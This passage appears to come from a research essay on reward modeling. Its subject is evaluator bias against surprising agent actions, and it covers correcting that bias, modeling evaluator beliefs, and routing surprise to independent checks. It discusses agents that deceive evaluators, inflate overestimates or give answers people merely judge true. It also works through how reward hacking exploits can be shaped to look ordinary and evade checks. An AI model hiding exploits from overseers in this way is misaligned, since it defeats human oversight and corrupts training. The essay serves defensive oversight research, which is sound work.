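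Asking the agent for its reasons can help when the evaluator has overlooked something. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on an agent's behavior cannot guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback in training is correct. In one example, an agent answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but nobody has measured the sunshine. An honest agent would give its best guess about the sunshine, while another agent would say whatever people would judge to be true. Both agents give the same answers in training if people judge those answers correctly, so the feedback cannot favor the honest one.

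The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that most agents would mislead people. Still, the two agents differ when an agent knows something its evaluator doesn't, which is when an explanation of a surprising action would be most useful. Style can also mislead, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people are more likely to believe a confident statement. Evaluators should therefore ask for something they can check, such as a predicted result or a test that would fail if the agent were wrong. Training should reward the result of that check rather than how convincing the explanation was.

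### Estimating and removing the surprise term

Suppose that rater j gives item i the score

score = qᵢ + tⱼ + α log pᵢⱼ + noise,

where qᵢ is the item's quality, tⱼ is how generous the rater is, and pᵢⱼ is the probability the rater gave the item beforehand. If two equally generous raters gave the same item probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, their scores should differ by 3.91α on average. Quality cancels because they rated the same item. Developers can therefore estimate α without knowing the quality of any item, as long as raters differ in what they expect.

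Awuni and colleagues show why comparing different items can mislead. They had four families of AI models judge answers from all four, and asked whether judges favored their own family. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave a bias of 16 percentage points for Qwen and almost none for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, both biases were 7.6 points.

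Judges also found answers by their own family easier to predict. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated family preference fell by 61 percent. They describe this result as descriptive, not as proof that familiarity caused the preference. They also didn't train on a reward with the familiarity term removed.

Removing the surprise penalty means subtracting α log p from each score. In the earlier two-action example with α = 0.1, this raises the familiar action's score from 0.53 back to 0.60 and the new one's from 0.34 back to 0.80. If developers wrongly set α to 0.2 in the correction, a new action with a quality of only 0.3 would score 0.76 and beat the familiar action at 0.67. The agent would then learn to favor unusual actions even when they are worse. Developers can reduce this risk by capping the correction and testing it on items that are both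 unexpected and wrong.

The correction also needs raters with different expectations, because α is estimated from the differences between their ratings. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar requirement. It separates features that should affect a reward from those that should not, and its proof assumes that the training data come from sufficiently different environments. Even when raters' expectations differ, a rater who expected an unusual method may also understand it better, so a higher score may reflect knowledge rather than familiarity.

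In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) learn how a group of evaluators turns ratings on separate criteria into an overall score, without needing predictions. They assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. They then flag evaluators whose overall scores don't match their own ratings. In a simplified model of decisions at a 2026 machine-learning conference, removing these mismatches changed nearly 16 percent of the decisions. A similar method could flag a surprising action that got good marks for correctness and safety but a poor overall score. It would miss cases where surprise had already lowered the mark for correctness.

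### Calibrating and weighting brain signals

Calibration should include correct actions that observers did not expect, labeled as correct, to help the decoder separate surprise from error. For example, a robot could usually take one route to a visible target and occasionally take another that is just as good. If the decoder cannot tell right actions from wrong ones when observers expect both equally, the errors it reports probably reflect surprise.

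Another check is to present rare events that are neither good nor bad, such as occasional sounds. If the decoder classifies these as errors, it is probably responding to rarity. Poole and Lee describe the error-related potential as having a positive peak 200 to 500 milliseconds after an event, and the P300, which is larger for rarer events, falls within that period. These checks would lengthen calibration, and observers may get bored or start to expect the unusual actions.

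Developers can also give the brain signal less weight, especially late in training. In the earlier example of two successful routes, cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the unfamiliar route's penalty from 9 points to 3, so the agent would keep that route even if its advantage at the task were smaller. This helps only if the agent has another source of reward, because lowering the weight of the only signal does not change which action scores highest.

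### Modeling what the evaluator sees and believes

Another approach treats a rating as a response to what the evaluator believes happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of an agent's work. If the evaluator sees observation o, the value that person expects is

Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all possible sequences of events s,

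where B(s | o) is how likely the evaluator thinks s is, and G(s) is what s is really worth to that person.

Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see is determined entirely by what happened, an agent that is optimal for their feedback but not for their real goals must make people overestimate it more than a truly optimal agent would, sacrifice real value to keep them from underestimating it, or both. In one example, a successful software installation produces no messages, and an evaluator who is too skeptical of silence pushes the agent to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. An agent that chooses a familiar but worse method to avoid a surprised reaction makes a similar sacrifice.

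Knowing the evaluator's beliefs can help recover G, but not always. Suppose an evaluator sees an unfamiliar repair, thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being sound and an 80 percent chance of hiding the bug, and rates it 0.2. The evaluator might value a sound repair at 1 and a hidden bug at 0, but valuing a sound repair at 0 and a hidden bug at 0.25 would produce the same rating. Now suppose that test results raise the evaluator's confidence in the repair to 90 percent and the rating to 0.9. Only the first pair of values fits both ratings. Developers can therefore learn what the evaluator values by having an action rated again with more information, provided they know how the evaluator's beliefs changed.

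Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for comparisons. Even unlimited comparisons leave G uncertain if some nonzero change to it could come from a reward function and would not alter the expected value of any observation. If no such change exists, the comparisons determine G up to a constant, which does not affect the best policy, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in G.

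They also ran four small tests with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew. Standard training failed in all four, while training that took the beliefs into account found the best policy in three. In one of those three, the feedback still left G uncertain, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

People don't hold beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that they judge features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. A rating is the sum of the values of the features that the evaluator believes are present. Developers can recover the true value of any behavior whose real features are a weighted combination of the features that evaluators believed they saw in the examples.

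In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four programs and misses a security flaw in one. The ratings then contain no information about how bad such flaws are, and even a reward that favors them fits the data. Adding one program in which the evaluator notices a flaw solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the other flaw. The same reasoning applies to surprise. If an evaluator believes that every unfamiliar program is faulty, developers cannot tell from the ratings whether the evaluator dislikes faults or unfamiliarity. They would need at least one unfamiliar program that the evaluator recognizes as sound.

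Lang and Forré also show that developers do not need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A broader model works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback leaves no uncertainty in the broader model. But a broader model can leave more uncertainty. They suggest building the broader model from the internal features of large AI models but have not tested this.

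*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) separates a person's goals from their beliefs about the future. Someone who compares two short clips of a game may prefer the one that seems more likely to lead to a win. The paper's model scores each clip as the rewards within it plus the value the person expects from its final position. If the person wrongly thinks an unfamiliar move leads to a lost position, the model can treat the mistake as part of that expected value and leave the goal of winning unchanged. An agent that knows the game better can then pursue the goal without copying the mistake.

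A model based on advantages can't recover a person's goals unless the person's beliefs are correct, because it infers the wrong goal when the person's forecast is wrong. Marklund and Van Roy prove that their model recovers the right goals if a reward function can express those goals and people judge clips by what they imagine will happen afterward. In simulations, their model also worked when beliefs were mistaken. But it would not help if people disliked unfamiliar moves regardless of what they expected to follow.

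Developers can also infer beliefs from known goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. Researchers could therefore use their choices to estimate how the players thought serve direction affected their chances. Because probe items have known quality, they could similarly reveal an evaluator's mistaken beliefs.

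### Keeping surprise as a reason to investigate

Surprising behavior is sometimes a real exploit, in which the agent earns reward without doing the task, so surprise is a useful warning. Developers can use it to decide which actions to check, then base the reward on what the check finds rather than on the surprise itself. Checking a sound but unfamiliar action takes time but doesn't lower its reward, and an exploit earns no reward if the check catches it.

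The check should not depend on the same expectations that caused the surprise. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) uses a separate evaluator that receives signals from outside systems instead of text the agent wrote. TinyV, the small model that reviewed answers another checker had rejected, showed that a second check can improve training with little extra computation, though rejection rather than surprise triggered its reviews.

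In the earlier example with a 5 percent error rate, surprising actions were much more likely than average to be wrong, but once the agent's mistakes became plausible, surprising actions were no more likely than average to be wrong. Developers therefore also need to check a random sample of unsurprising actions, so they can tell when surprise no longer helps them find errors.

Random checks also matter because training can teach an agent to hide an exploit. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.8 and an undetected exploit scores 1. If developers check every surprising action but only 5 percent of ordinary ones, an exploit that looks ordinary averages 0.95, even if it scores 0 when caught. For the honest solution to score higher on average, a caught exploit would have to score below −3, or developers would have to check more than 20 percent of ordinary actions. A surprise penalty creates the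 same incentive to make exploits look ordinary, and it also punishes honest solutions that look unusual.

If a check can't settle whether an action was right, developers can leave the action out of training, though they may still need to stop the agent from carrying it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommends human decisions at set points that depend on an action's risk and whether it can be reversed. An agent that proposes deleting a database in an unfamiliar way should have to wait for approval, but the delay should not count as evidence that the plan was wrong.

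The case for using surprise this way rests on reasoning and on tests of parts of the approach. To test the whole approach, researchers could train one agent with a penalty for surprise and another with checks triggered by surprise, give both the same review budget, and compare how many exploits and how many good unfamiliar solutions remain after training.
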